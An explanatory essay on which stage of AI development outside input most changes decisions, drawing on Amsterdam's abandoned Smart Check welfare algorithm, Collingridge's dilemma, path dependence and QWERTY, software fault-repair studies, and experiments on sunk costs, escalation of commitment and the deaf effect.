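# At Which Stage of Development Outside Input Changes Decisions About AI Systems

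## The stages of building an AI system and how outside influence is measured

Outside input means information, objections or test results from people who do not belong to the organisation building an AI system. It comes from independent testers, auditors, regulators, advocacy groups, members of the public and affected people. Affected people are all those the system has an effect on, whether or not they ever use it. Companies and public bodies ask for outside input at times ranging from the first discussion of what a system is for to years after its release, and how much the input achieves depends partly on when they ask.

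An organisation consults people when it asks for their views and hears them. Those views change a decision only if the organisation then builds, releases or withdraws something that it would otherwise have handled differently. Such a change is hard to measure, mainly because nobody can observe how the project would have gone without the consultation. Minutes and an attendance list prove little more than that a meeting took place.

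Both events occurred in Smart Check, Amsterdam's attempt to find doubtful welfare applications with an algorithm. The city began designing it in 2019 and abandoned it in late 2023. The record is unusually full because the city gave several versions of the model to Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The Pulitzer Center republished their account as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). A language model, the kind of system behind a chat assistant, goes through much the same stages, with far more money committed in the middle stages.

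### From purpose to withdrawal

Work starts with a purpose and with problem formulation, when a team turns a real-world aim into a task for a system, with a target to predict or optimise. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives the example of a bank that wants to lend to creditworthy people and ends up predicting the probability of a missed payment. Someone has to choose that prediction as a proxy for creditworthiness. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, drew on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team and concluded that a project's fairness often depends as much on this choice as on the finished model. Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer people needlessly while catching more faulty welfare applications, so it chose to score each application for the likelihood of major errors. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate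 who advised the city informally, asked why it did not instead look for people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. The developer of a language model decides at this stage whom the model is for and whether it will only answer questions or also act on a user's behalf.

The next decisions are about data, namely which examples the system learns from and which facts it may use. Smart Check learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 characteristics, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam's Civic AI Lab pointed out that if caseworkers had made more mistakes with one ethnic group in the past, the model could learn those mistakes as though they were facts about the group. Choosing different characteristics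 would not remove this problem. For a language model, the equivalent decisions are which texts and languages the developer includes and what it filters out.

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training a language model. It uses very large amounts of text and fixes the model's size and most of what it learns. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 arithmetic operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Smart Check had no such stage. A team can refit a model with 15 inputs and a few thousand examples at little cost.

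Post-training then shapes how the pretrained model behaves, including its tone, the requests it refuses, and its skill at particular kinds of work. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, which summarises the same international report, improvements in capability increasingly come from this stage. Much of what users experience is therefore still undecided after pretraining, the developer's largest expense.

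During testing, the team decides which faults to repair and whether to continue the project. Testers of language models use red-teaming, deliberately trying to make a model fail or cause harm, and external evaluation, structured testing by an organisation other than the developer. Amsterdam's analysts ran their first model in May 2022. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men. The team went back to the data, gave some past cases more weight and others less, and produced a version that wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants at equal rates. Projects often return to earlier stages like this, so the order of the stages describes only the first pass.

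At release, the builder decides who gets access and on what terms. Amsterdam chose to pilot its algorithm on live benefit applications from April to July 2023, according to the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*. The algorithm only gave advice. One employee checked each flag, a second investigated, and a third decided on the benefit. A language-model developer can offer the model as an online service, which it can change at any time, or publish the model for download, in which case it cannot recall the copies.

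Once a system is in operation, there are still decisions to make about monitoring, updates and limits on use. The Smart Check pilot processed nearly 1,600 applications. The system flagged more people than caseworkers did, was no better at finding doubtful cases, and was now biased against women and Dutch nationals. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes how developers of general-purpose models spread safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring so that the failure of any one does less damage. This approach leaves room to add a safeguard quite late.

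Withdrawing a system involves deciding what will replace it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the Amsterdam pilot in November 2023, and the city returned to a caseworker process that its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. A company that retires a language model has to decide how long to keep serving customers who have built products on it.

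### How large a change is

Changes differ in how much of a project they alter. The smallest affect wording or the interface, such as a clearer letter to applicants or a warning above a chat window. A parameter change goes further and adjusts one setting or input, such as the score above which an application counts as doubtful, while the rest of the system stays the same. An added safeguard puts a new check around the system, such as an employee who reviews every flag or a filter that blocks certain answers. A redesign alters the task, the data or the structure. The largest change is abandonment, a decision to stop building or using the system.

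This scale ranks effects on the project rather than effects on people. Lowering one threshold, for example, could send hundreds more applicants to an investigator.

Amsterdam's Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others, obtained a change near the bottom of the scale and asked for one at the top. City staff first presented their plan to the council in the autumn of 2021. In response to its comments, they cut the number of variables and removed some that could introduce bias, including age. The council remained opposed after two more meetings. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop, and that an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications are fraudulent. The city went ahead. In an account republished by the Pulitzer Center, Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing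 member, recalled that everyone on the council had been against the system. A survey measuring whether consultation had led to "any change" would still record Amsterdam as a success.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Asking outsiders as early as possible may not be enough, for a reason that David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can still steer it, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify interfering. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow", as quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018). In a fuller version of the passage, quoted in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*, Collingridge calls attempts to control a technology "difficult, and not rarely impossible". Later writers call this problem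 the dilemma of control, or the Collingridge dilemma.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that people know little about a new technology's effects because the technology is still changing, and its effects show only once people have deployed it, scaled it up and arranged other things around it. Collingridge used the word "entrenchment" for the later difficulty, when technologies have come to depend on one another so much that changing one requires changing many others.

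The book also offers ways to judge how bad the problem is in a given case. Collingridge defined control cost as the cost of remedying a mistaken decision. Where nobody can estimate that cost in advance, he advised choosing options with low fixed costs. He called a technology insensitive to error when people can find and correct a mistake quickly and the mistake makes little difference to the final pay-off. In case studies that included nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and the US space shuttle, he looked for signs of inflexibility: long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and reliance on specialised infrastructure. Pretraining a large language model shows all of these signs. Smart Check shows hardly any, since existing city staff built it for what the city put at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

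Critics have argued that the dilemma is too simple. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, identified three assumptions behind it, about time, knowledge and power, and objected that Collingridge was not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. They also argued that because much modern research has a declared purpose, people can debate that purpose at the outset, before anyone can predict the effects. Genus and Stirling drew a related point from Collingridge's own work, that knowing how similar decisions turned out may be enough to avoid big mistakes.

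The Participation Council's position in 2022 supports both replies. Its complaint about proportionality was about the system's purpose, so it required no forecast. Its members also had a precedent in the national algorithm for detecting childcare-benefit fraud, which contributed to a scandal in which the state wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents and the government resigned in 2021. Paul de Koning, who managed the Smart Check pilot, recalled that the council was very frightened of another scandal. But the council could not have known in 2022 that the live system would make errors that disadvantaged women. Early ignorance is therefore a matter of degree, and it limits predictions of particular faults more than objections to the whole idea.

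Early intervention also has drawbacks. The International AI Safety Report, quoted in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, warns governments that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

### Three conditions for a change

Collingridge's argument concerns what people know and what they can still change, but a decision also needs someone with authority who is willing to act. Outside input changes a decision only when the outsider knows something specific about the system, the organisation can still realistically change its choice, and the decision-maker acts on what the outsider reports.

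Because all three have to hold, their probabilities multiply. Write K for specific knowledge, O for an open choice and A for action:

P(change) = P(K) × P(O given K) × P(A given K and O)

The probabilities have to be conditional because the conditions are linked. For example, if someone learns of a fault because the system has been running for a year, many decisions are already settled by then. The figures below are invented and only illustrate the arithmetic.

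| Stage | Outsider knows something specific | Choice is open, given that knowledge | Decision-maker acts, given both | Chance of a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Late | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.054 |

With these numbers, outside input has the best chance of changing a decision in the middle stage, because outsiders know more than they did earlier and most choices are still open. This ordering could easily change. If outsiders learned enough from similar systems to raise their early knowledge from 0.2 to 0.4, the early chance would double to 0.18 and exceed the middle one. If a law required the decision-maker to respond, raising the chance of late action from 0.3 to 0.9, the late chance would rise to 0.162 and also exceed the middle one. The product also does not include the size of the change. A 9% chance of a redesign may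 well be worth more to affected people than a 15% chance of a new warning label.

In March 2022, the council in Amsterdam had a specific argument, and the choice was still wide open because the first test results were two months away and the model had not processed any live applications. But no decision-maker agreed with the council. De Koning doubted that the council would ever have approved and said there was "too much emotion" in the group. By November 2023 the city had spent more, but stopping was still cheap, and the pilot had produced evidence that the responsible official accepted. Some staff would have preferred another 12 months of testing.

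### How researchers measure influence

Researchers have four main ways to find out whether outside input changed a decision. They can search documents for a change and a stated reason for it. They can reconstruct the case, comparing dated drafts and interviews to see whether a change followed an objection and whether anything else explains it. They can ask the participants. Or they can ask the decision-maker what they would have done without the input.

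Each method misses some kinds of evidence. The city's Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check lists a data-protection assessment, a human-rights assessment and several other checks, but doesn't mention the Participation Council. A researcher who relied on the entry would conclude that the council had no effect. The deleted variables appear only in the reporters' reconstruction. The entry also still describes the model as better than staff at selecting applications to investigate, which the pilot disproved.

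A 1994 Dutch government review shows how much the method of measurement can change the result. Two ministries examined ten environmental impact assessments (EIAs), which are studies of a project's environmental effects required by law before approval, and interviewed the authorities and developers involved. They used three measures to judge whether each EIA had been effective, directly or indirectly, in the decision to approve the project. *The interminable issue of effectiveness* (Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues, 2004) reproduces the results.

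| Measure | Evidence | Effective | Ineffective | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Project documents and related sources | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Apparent | Documents plus a reconstruction of the case | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Perceived | The participants' own interpretation | 60% | 20% | 10% |

The remaining 10% in the last row is a project that had no authorisation decision. Each of the ten EIAs accounts for ten percentage points, so the sample is too small to give rates for the Netherlands or for EIA in general. Comparing the rows is more useful, because the cases stay the same and only the method changes. Reconstruction raised the number of effective EIAs from two to four while the number of ineffective ones stayed at five, which suggests that it mostly resolved cases the documents had left in doubt. When participants gave their own accounts, the number of ineffective cases dropped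 from five to two, and participants must have seen influence in at least one case where the reconstruction had found none.

Those participants may have remembered conversations that were never written down, or they may have exaggerated the merits of the process or their own role in it. Cashmore and colleagues point to evidence that people involved in EIA may overstate its influence when researchers ask about it in broad terms, and they hold that no objective measure of influence exists. An advocate of EIA could correctly quote 60% from this review and a sceptic 20%, so a percentage for "influence" means little unless one knows which method produced it.

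Asking whether a decision would have been different without the input comes closest to measuring whether the input changed it, and tends to give much lower figures. In one British study, planning officers thought the decision would have been reversed without the environmental impact assessment (EIA) in only 3% of cases, although 35% credited the EIA with substantial or considerable influence on their recommendations. These answers are guesses by people with a stake in how their decisions look. The question also misses deterrence, since a developer who expects strong objections may never propose the worst version of a project.

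Groot Wassink's decision in Amsterdam is hard to classify for the same reason. The pilot's results came from the city's own monitoring and gave him grounds to stop whether or not anyone outside had objected. But when he explained the decision to the city council a few months later, he said that continuing would have been very difficult to justify and that some parties "would have rightly criticized" him. The Participation Council had asked for this outcome 20 months earlier, but it is unclear how much its request influenced him.

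## Why earlier choices limit later ones

Amsterdam could end Smart Check easily in 2023 because almost nothing else depended on it. Many projects become harder to stop as they proceed. This is an example of path dependence, in which earlier choices make some later choices easier and others harder or impossible. When path dependence is strong, a builder can have good reasons to leave a fault in place even after an outsider has correctly identified it.

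### Typewriters and lock-in

The best-known case is the typewriter keyboard. According to *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985), the Milwaukee printer Christopher Latham Sholes spent six years from 1867 rearranging the keys of his typewriter so that its typebars would jam less often. The arms maker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873, and its mechanics nearly finished the QWERTY layout. QWERTY was still not secure at the start of the 1880s, when the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival designs without typebars didn't need a layout that reduced jamming, and some offered an "Ideal" keyboard, whose main row held ten letters that are enough to spell over 70% of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

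David attributes QWERTY's persistence to touch typing, which began in the late 1880s on Remington's keyboard. Three conditions then held the layout in place. The first was technical interrelatedness, meaning that a typewriter was worth more to an employer who could hire people trained on it. The second was economies of scale, since every additional QWERTY machine or typist made QWERTY a better choice for the next person. The third was that the investment was hard to reverse, because typists could not easily unlearn a layout. Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, so they adapted their machines to the typists.

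The same conditions applied to railways. *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history website EH.net, notes that new lines nearly always used the gauge of the lines they connected to, even when their engineers preferred another.

The economist W. Brian Arthur modeled this mechanism, first in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). Buyers arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, X and Y. Half prefer X and half prefer Y, but each technology also becomes more useful as more people adopt it. In an invented example, a buyer gets 10 from the preferred technology and 5 from the other, plus 2 for every earlier adopter of the one they choose. Once X is three adopters ahead, every later buyer chooses X, even those who prefer Y, because the lead is worth at least 6 and the preference only 5. *Arthur's model of competing technologies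 with increasing returns*, a later restatement, calls this threshold an absorbing barrier.

Six buyers, three of each kind, can produce very different markets depending only on the order in which they arrive:

| Order of arrival | Adopters of X | Adopters of Y |
|---|---|---|
| The three who prefer X come first | 6 | 0 |
| The two kinds alternate | 3 | 3 |
| The three who prefer Y come first | 0 | 6 |

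If buyers arrive at random, technologies X and Y start with equal chances of taking over the market, and one does so after nine buyers on average. If the first two buyers both prefer X, its chance of winning rises from 1/2 to 5/6. Reversing the outcome also becomes more expensive over time. A subsidy of just over 1 can bring a buyer who prefers Y back to Y when X leads by three, but the subsidy must exceed 41 when X leads by 23. Arthur (1989) concluded in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that a market can lock into a technology that may be inefficient and is hard to dislodge with ordinary taxes or subsidies.

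The result depends on the bonus for earlier adopters. Without it, each buyer follows their own preference, and each technology ends up with about half the market. So time alone does not close off a choice; something also has to accumulate around it.

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, doubt that harmful lock-in happens often. They dispute David's history of the keyboard and point out that people who can foresee a better outcome have a reason to pay for it. For example, the owner of a superior technology can subsidise its first users and recover the money later. Their main example is the home video recorder. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but buyers wanted longer recordings, and by mid-1979 VHS was outselling Betamax there by more than two to one.

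This is good evidence that a rival can overcome an early lead when customers can see the difference and care about it. It is less reassuring for people who are affected but are not customers. Welfare applicants in Amsterdam, for example, could not have bought a different algorithm, and no rival supplier stood to profit from treating them better.

### How organisations narrow their options

In a single organisation, unlike in a market, a manager can order a change. Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2009) argue in *Organizational Path Dependence* that organisations can still lose their options, in a process with three phases. In the preformation phase, the options are broad, though existing routines and culture already favour some of them. A decision may then set off a self-reinforcing process. This critical juncture begins the formation phase, in which one way of working becomes dominant, the range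 of options narrows, and the original choice becomes progressively harder to reverse. In the lock-in phase, people keep reproducing the pattern even when a better one is available. They describe lock-in in organisations as a corridor, with some room left to vary the details.

Four mechanisms can drive the middle phase. Coordination effects arise because a shared rule saves more effort as more people follow it. Learning effects make a task easier to repeat with practice. Complementarity effects arise when activities are worth more together than apart. Adaptive expectations lead people to adopt what they think others will adopt.

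All four could affect the bank that uses missed payments as a stand-in for creditworthiness. Its analysts would become expert in payment records, its branches would base their procedures on the score, its auditors would design tests for it, and new staff would learn to use it because they expected the bank to keep it. Changing all of this could take years, even though refitting the model to a different target might take only an afternoon.

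This partly answers Liebert and Schmidt's complaint that Collingridge left "early" and "late" vague. On this account, input is late once the self-reinforcing process is well under way, which could take months in one project and a decade in another.

### When a correct finding comes too late

A late finding can fail to change a decision even when there is no self-reinforcing process and no one is being stubborn. Suppose a builder can choose between designs A and B, each of which costs 100. An outsider then shows that A will be worth 130 and B 160. If the builder hears this at the start, B is the better choice, with a net gain of 60 compared with 30 for A.

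Now suppose the builder has already spent 90 on A. Finishing A costs another 10, for a net gain of 120 from that point on. Switching to B costs 50, because some of the work carries over, and yields 110. The builder should finish A. The 90 already spent plays no part in this reasoning, since it is gone either way. What matters is that A is now cheap to finish and B is not. (People also cling to projects because of what they have spent, but the example needs no such bias.)

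The same assumptions give the result at other points. If 90 spent on A saves 50 on B, five-ninths of the work on A is reusable.

| Already spent on A | Net gain from finishing A | Net gain from switching to B | Advantage of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| 45 | 75 | 85 | 10 |
| 67.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 0 |
| 90 | 120 | 110 | −10 |

The finding is equally true in every row, but it is worth 30 to the builder at the start and nothing once spending has passed 67.5. This limit depends on how much of the work on A can be reused for B. If that share is r, switching pays as long as spending on A is below 30 / (1 − r). The limit is 30 if none of the work can be reused. If all of it can, there is no limit, and the builder should switch however late the finding comes.

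Sydow and colleagues would not call this path dependence, a term they reserve for self-reinforcing processes. They object that if past investment were enough, every investment would count. The distinction matters in practice because the cost of switching in the example is known and limited, whereas in a self-reinforcing process, growing numbers of users and routines can raise that cost long after the builder has stopped spending.

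The calculation also depends on whose gains and losses it includes. Suppose A does harm worth 15 to people outside the organisation, B does none, and the builder's figure of 130 leaves the harm out. Including it reduces the gain from finishing A from 120 to 105, so switching to B, which yields 110, becomes the better choice even at the last stage. Sydow and colleagues make the related point that anyone who calls a lock-in inefficient must say for whom. A builder that counts only its own gains and losses may therefore act rationally in setting aside a late finding, even though switching would be better for everyone concerned, taken together.

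Liebowitz and Margolis classify path dependence by whether anybody made a mistake. In first-degree path dependence, an early choice persists but does no harm. In the second degree, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known that at the time. In the third degree, people failed to reach a better outcome that was feasible given what they knew or could have found out. Their 1998 encyclopedia entry, *Path Dependence*, adds a category from the legal scholar Mark Roe for a path that is not the best but is not worth fixing. Design A fits this category after 90 has been spent.

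In the second degree, no one could have known about A's weakness before work began, so asking outsiders earlier would have achieved nothing. In the third, affected people already knew and the builder could have learned it from them for less than 30, so the loss was avoidable. In Amsterdam, the Participation Council's objection was available in time, but the live pilot's errors against women were discovered too late.

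### Do changes really become steeply dearer?

Software engineers have long believed that earlier choices limit later ones. The belief rests largely on Barry Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), which drew on data from large systems of the 1970s at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. The book shows that the cost of fixing a fault rises about a hundredfold between the start of a large project and delivery, but much less in small projects.

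Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced the evidence for this effect and found it thin. Nearly every citation they followed led back to Boehm's book or related work, and the original data points had never been published. One later table cited nine "studies" of the effect, but only Boehm's used data from multiple real projects. Others were invented examples or a pen-and-paper exercise. They also surveyed practising engineers, and the 16 who rated the claim that requirements errors cost most to fix in production still gave it a median score of 5 out of 5.

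The authors then tested the belief on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, including banking systems, web portals and medical devices. Developers had logged their working time in minutes, along with the phase in which each fault arose and the phase in which someone removed it. The authors divided the time spent on a removal task by the number of faults it dealt with. These are some of the median times per fault:

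| Where the fault arose | Early removal | Removal at system test |
|---|---|---|
| Before development | 10 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Requirements | 13 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Design | 11 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Code | 10 minutes | 13 minutes |

The only statistically significant increase was for faults from the planning phase, which took 8 minutes to resolve at the requirements review and 24 at unit test, when developers check individual pieces of code. This threefold rise is far smaller than a hundredfold one. Times for the slowest tenth of cases did not rise dramatically either. For requirements faults, the threshold for this tenth rose from 42 minutes at the requirements review to 126 at system test.

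These results undermine the steep curve as a general law, but they come mostly from small, short projects, with a median team of six people and a median length of 61 days. All the teams used the Team Software Process, a method of planning and logging work that came from the employer of two of the authors. The data also stop at delivery, so they don't measure the effort of changing a product that customers already rely on. The logs record only faults that somebody removed, so they would contain no repair time for a fundamental objection that a team judged too expensive to act on.

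The older evidence on large systems is mixed. At an industry workshop, participants reported that fixing a fault in a large project after delivery cost 137 times as much as fixing it early at Toshiba, and 117 times as much at IBM, but they did not provide the raw data. On a million-line missile defence system, however, design changes took about twice the effort of changes to the code and tests. Boehm attributed this to a process that had dealt with architectural risks early. Together, the studies suggest that repairs remain easy when a fault is local and the system's main structure is sound. They provide much less evidence on how hard it is to change that structure or the system's purpose.

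### What stays changeable in an AI system

Smart Check resembles the small projects in the 2016 study, since its team could refit the first model at little cost. The system's purpose would have been much harder to change. The city's past investigations all concerned people who had applied for welfare, so the records contained little about the people Hans de Zwart had in mind, who were eligible but had not applied. Looking for them would have required new data, new measures of success and probably different staff.

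In most AI systems, problem formulation limits later choices because the target determines which examples a team collects and what it counts as an error. The data then limit what the team can change. It can easily rebalance the examples it has, but it cannot recover a fact that nobody recorded. Similarly, if a team leaves out most text in some language when training a language model, the gap is hard to fix afterward because the model has had little chance to learn from that text.

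Pretraining adds a very large cost. A run of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million, assuming that one specialised chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Both assumptions are round numbers, and the total excludes staff, failed runs and preparatory experiments. If an outsider shows after such a run that the training text was unsuitable, the developer can reuse its software and much of its data but has to pay for the computing again.

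Developers can act on many other findings without repeating pretraining. Post-training can still change how the model behaves. Developers can rewrite the standing instructions, which are text placed ahead of every conversation, in minutes. They can also change the filters, which are separate programs that check what goes into the model or comes out of it, and the limits on who may use the model and for what. These changes reuse nearly all the earlier work, so even a very late finding can be worth acting on. The exception is a model that people have already downloaded, because the developer doesn't control the instructions or filters on their copies.

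A correction that takes less effort may also be weaker. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) raises the concern that safety measures introduced late may be superficial and easily removed by someone who trains the model further, while those introduced too early may damage the model's abilities before it has learned basic language. Earlier research had applied such measures uniformly from the start of pretraining, so it could not compare different times.

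The comparison used a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers pretrained it on educational web pages, mathematics, code and artificially generated text, and introduced the safety measures at different points in training. With ordinary text generation, the model was safest when the measures began in the middle of training. With SafeBeam, a technique that guides the model towards safer text as it writes, starting the measures at the beginning helped.

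So the best time to start depended on how the developer meant to use the model afterwards, and it was not always the earliest. This is mildly encouraging for outside input. A developer who learns of a problem partway through pretraining could apply a safety measure from the latest checkpoint (a saved version of the model) onward, without necessarily losing much by having missed the start. But the model was tiny by current standards, and the comparison was only between moments within pretraining, so it does not establish how a measure added in pretraining compares with a correction made after it.

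After release, the obstacles to changing a model lie with the developer's customers rather than its computers. A business may write instructions to suit the model's behavior, test its products against that behavior and train its employees to work with the results. These customers are in the position of David's typists. The developer might be able to alter the model in a day, but thousands of firms would then have to adjust. An early customer with a handful of users can accept a change much more easily than the same customer two years later.

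Developers of language models have one advantage over Amsterdam because they usually build another model. Evidence about training data that comes too late for one model may reach the team before it has settled the data for the next, when the choice between A and B is open again. A city that builds a single welfare algorithm may never get a chance to use what it has learned.

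## Why late findings are discounted

Suppose design A will be worth 130 when finished and design B will be worth 160. A builder has spent 90 on A and needs another 10 to finish it. If switching to B would cost 50, the builder should finish A, because 130 − 10 = 120 is more than 160 − 50 = 110. If more of the work carries over and switching costs only 30, B is worth 160 − 30 = 130, and the builder should switch. Staying with A because of the 90 already spent would then lose the builder 10. The 90 is a sunk cost, money that no later decision can recover, and letting it influence the choice is the sunk-cost effect. Escalation of commitment is a broader term for putting more into a course of action after evidence that it is failing.

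An outsider can't tell a sensible builder from a biased one, because both finish A after hearing that B is the better design. The outsider rarely knows how much time and money switching would take, and a builder who wants to carry on has a reason to exaggerate. Most of the evidence for a bias therefore comes from experiments, where researchers can set those amounts themselves.

### Responsibility for the first decision

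These experiments follow the design that Barry Staw, an organisational psychologist, used in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). He had 240 business students play the finance chief of a company in decline. Some of them chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research, while others learned that somebody else had already chosen. They all then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had either recovered or kept losing money, before dividing a further $20 million between the two. When the division had kept losing money, students who had chosen it themselves gave it about $13 million on average, while those who had inherited the choice gave it a little over $9 million. Staw's explanation was that people spend more to justify their earlier choice.

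Later researchers have had trouble reproducing Staw's result. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online replication record, lists two attempts, one with a mixed outcome and one that failed. The failed attempt, from 2021, had 365 participants, who simply gave more money to whichever project looked more promising. It left out a step in which Staw's students briefly justified their first choice, which could matter if self-justification drives the effect. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support for Staw. Replacing the manager who started a project may make the organisation more willing to listen, but this evidence is too uneven to rely on.

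### Money spent and nearness to completion

In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) gave each college student one version of a simpler question. An airline company is developing a plane that radar cannot detect when a rival starts selling one that is faster and far more economical. Should the company still spend the money on its own plane?

| Version | Already spent | Still to spend | Said yes |
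|---|---|---|---|
| You are the president; the plane is 90% complete | 90% of $10 million | $1 million | 41 of 48 (85%) |
| You are the president; an employee proposes the plane | Nothing | $1 million | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| The same proposal for a costlier plane | Nothing | $10 million | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| "Acme Airlines" is the company; the plane is 90% complete | 90% of $10 million | $1 million | 37 of 58 (64%) |
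| "Acme Airlines" is the company; an employee proposes the plane | Nothing | $1 million | 2 of 37 (5%) |

The gap between 85% and 17% is very large, but the comparison has a weakness. In the second row, $1 million buys a whole plane, and students may have expected a plane at that price to be poor. Arkes and Blumer added the third row to address this, but there the company has to pay ten times as much for its plane. No row offers the same plane for the same remaining cost with no money already spent. Some of the students who wanted to finish may have thought $1 million was a low price for a $10 million aircraft.

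In a separate test, students whose company had already spent the money were also more optimistic. They put the plane's chance of financial success at 41% on average, compared with 34% for those starting from nothing. An outsider who reports a fault late may therefore be arguing with people who sincerely rate the project more highly than they would have at the start.

The bottom two rows suggest that a project's past spending could also sway a neutral reviewer who joins late. Students who judged somebody else's company were less inclined to finish the plane than those who imagined running it, but almost two-thirds still said yes.

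The aircraft question can't show whether people respond to the money spent or the progress made, because the two go together. Conlon and Garland (1993) varied them separately in decisions about a research project. Willingness to continue seemed to depend on progress towards completion rather than on the amount spent. In *Too Close to Quit* (1998), the same pair repeated the work with experienced bank managers, Chinese graduate students and advanced MBA students. They again found strong effects of completion and no sign of the typical sunk-cost effect. They suggest that as the end approaches, finishing replaces the goals the project was meant to serve.

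As with design A, finishing a project that is nearly done can be sensible. It is a mistake if the result would be worth less than the remaining cost, as the rival's better plane was meant to suggest.

Whether resistance comes from sunk costs or from nearness to completion affects when outsiders can expect developers to listen. Once a developer has pretrained a language model, it has spent most of the money but may still be months from release. If sunk costs were the main obstacle, a finding made then would already meet most of the resistance it would meet just before launch. If nearness to completion is the obstacle, resistance should still be moderate at that point and grow as the launch approaches, even if the developer spends little more. The experiments with bank managers and MBA students support the second prediction, though none of them involved developing a language model.

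People near the end of a project may also hide its faults. *The Consequences of Completion* (2011) reports three studies, one of groups and two of individuals, that linked being close to completion with a tendency to conceal negative information. Such concealment would leave outsiders with less information as well as less attention.

Some builders have arranged for outside input to come late, counting on it to be discounted. Arkes and Blumer quote an American nuclear executive who said in 1981 that the industry's trick was to get new plants under construction before its opponents noticed. By the time they challenged a licence, he said, "no one in their right mind will stop us".

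### How large the effects are

*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) is a meta-analysis that combines results from more than 35 years of research on the causes of escalation. Personal responsibility, sunk costs and nearness to completion were all associated with more escalation. Because many of the combined studies are like Staw's, the meta-analysis does not settle the doubts that the later replications raised.

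Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, looked only at money already spent. They separated decisions about using something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket, from decisions about continuing a project. Across 62 samples of project decisions, sunk costs raised the tendency to continue by 0.44 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, then about 62% of the time a randomly chosen person who has already invested will be keener to continue than a randomly chosen person who has not, compared with 50% if sunk costs had no effect. Results varied far more between samples than chance would explain, and many of the experiments did not separate money from other influences, so some of the 0.44 may be due to how close the project was to completion.

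Roth and colleagues also found that people gradually stop caring what they paid for a ticket, but that in projects the sunk-cost effect was stronger when a long time separated the first investment from the next. Waiting a year for an outside review may therefore not make a team more detached.

### The deaf effect

In experiments on sunk costs, all participants get the same bad news from a source they have no reason to doubt, but in real projects a particular person has to deliver it. Researchers who study software projects use the term "deaf effect" for managers' failure to hear, accept or act on a report of trouble. The term came out of interviews with information-systems auditors, whose job includes checking on such projects. One auditor wrote report after report until the company thanked him over lunch and told him it no longer needed him.

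In *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects*, Cuellar, Keil and Johnson (2006) reproduced the situation in a role-playing experiment and varied the credibility of the auditor who brought the warning. A more credible auditor made the message seem more relevant, and people who found it relevant were more willing to abandon the failing course of action. The auditor's gender, which has nothing to do with the quality of the evidence, also affected how relevant the message seemed.

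Cuellar (2007), in *A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response*, describes a follow-up experiment that came close to the decision an AI developer makes before release. In it, 105 undergraduates played a project leader who had just received a report of serious problems and had to either put the system into use or hold it back for more testing. The experiment varied the messenger's credibility and whether reporting problems was part of the messenger's job. Both influenced how relevant the warning seemed, as did the leader's own sense of the risk. Lee, Cuellar and colleagues (2014), in *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation*, likewise found that people ignored bad news from someone who lacked credibility or had no assigned role in reporting it. These papers share authors and a method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent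 studies would be.

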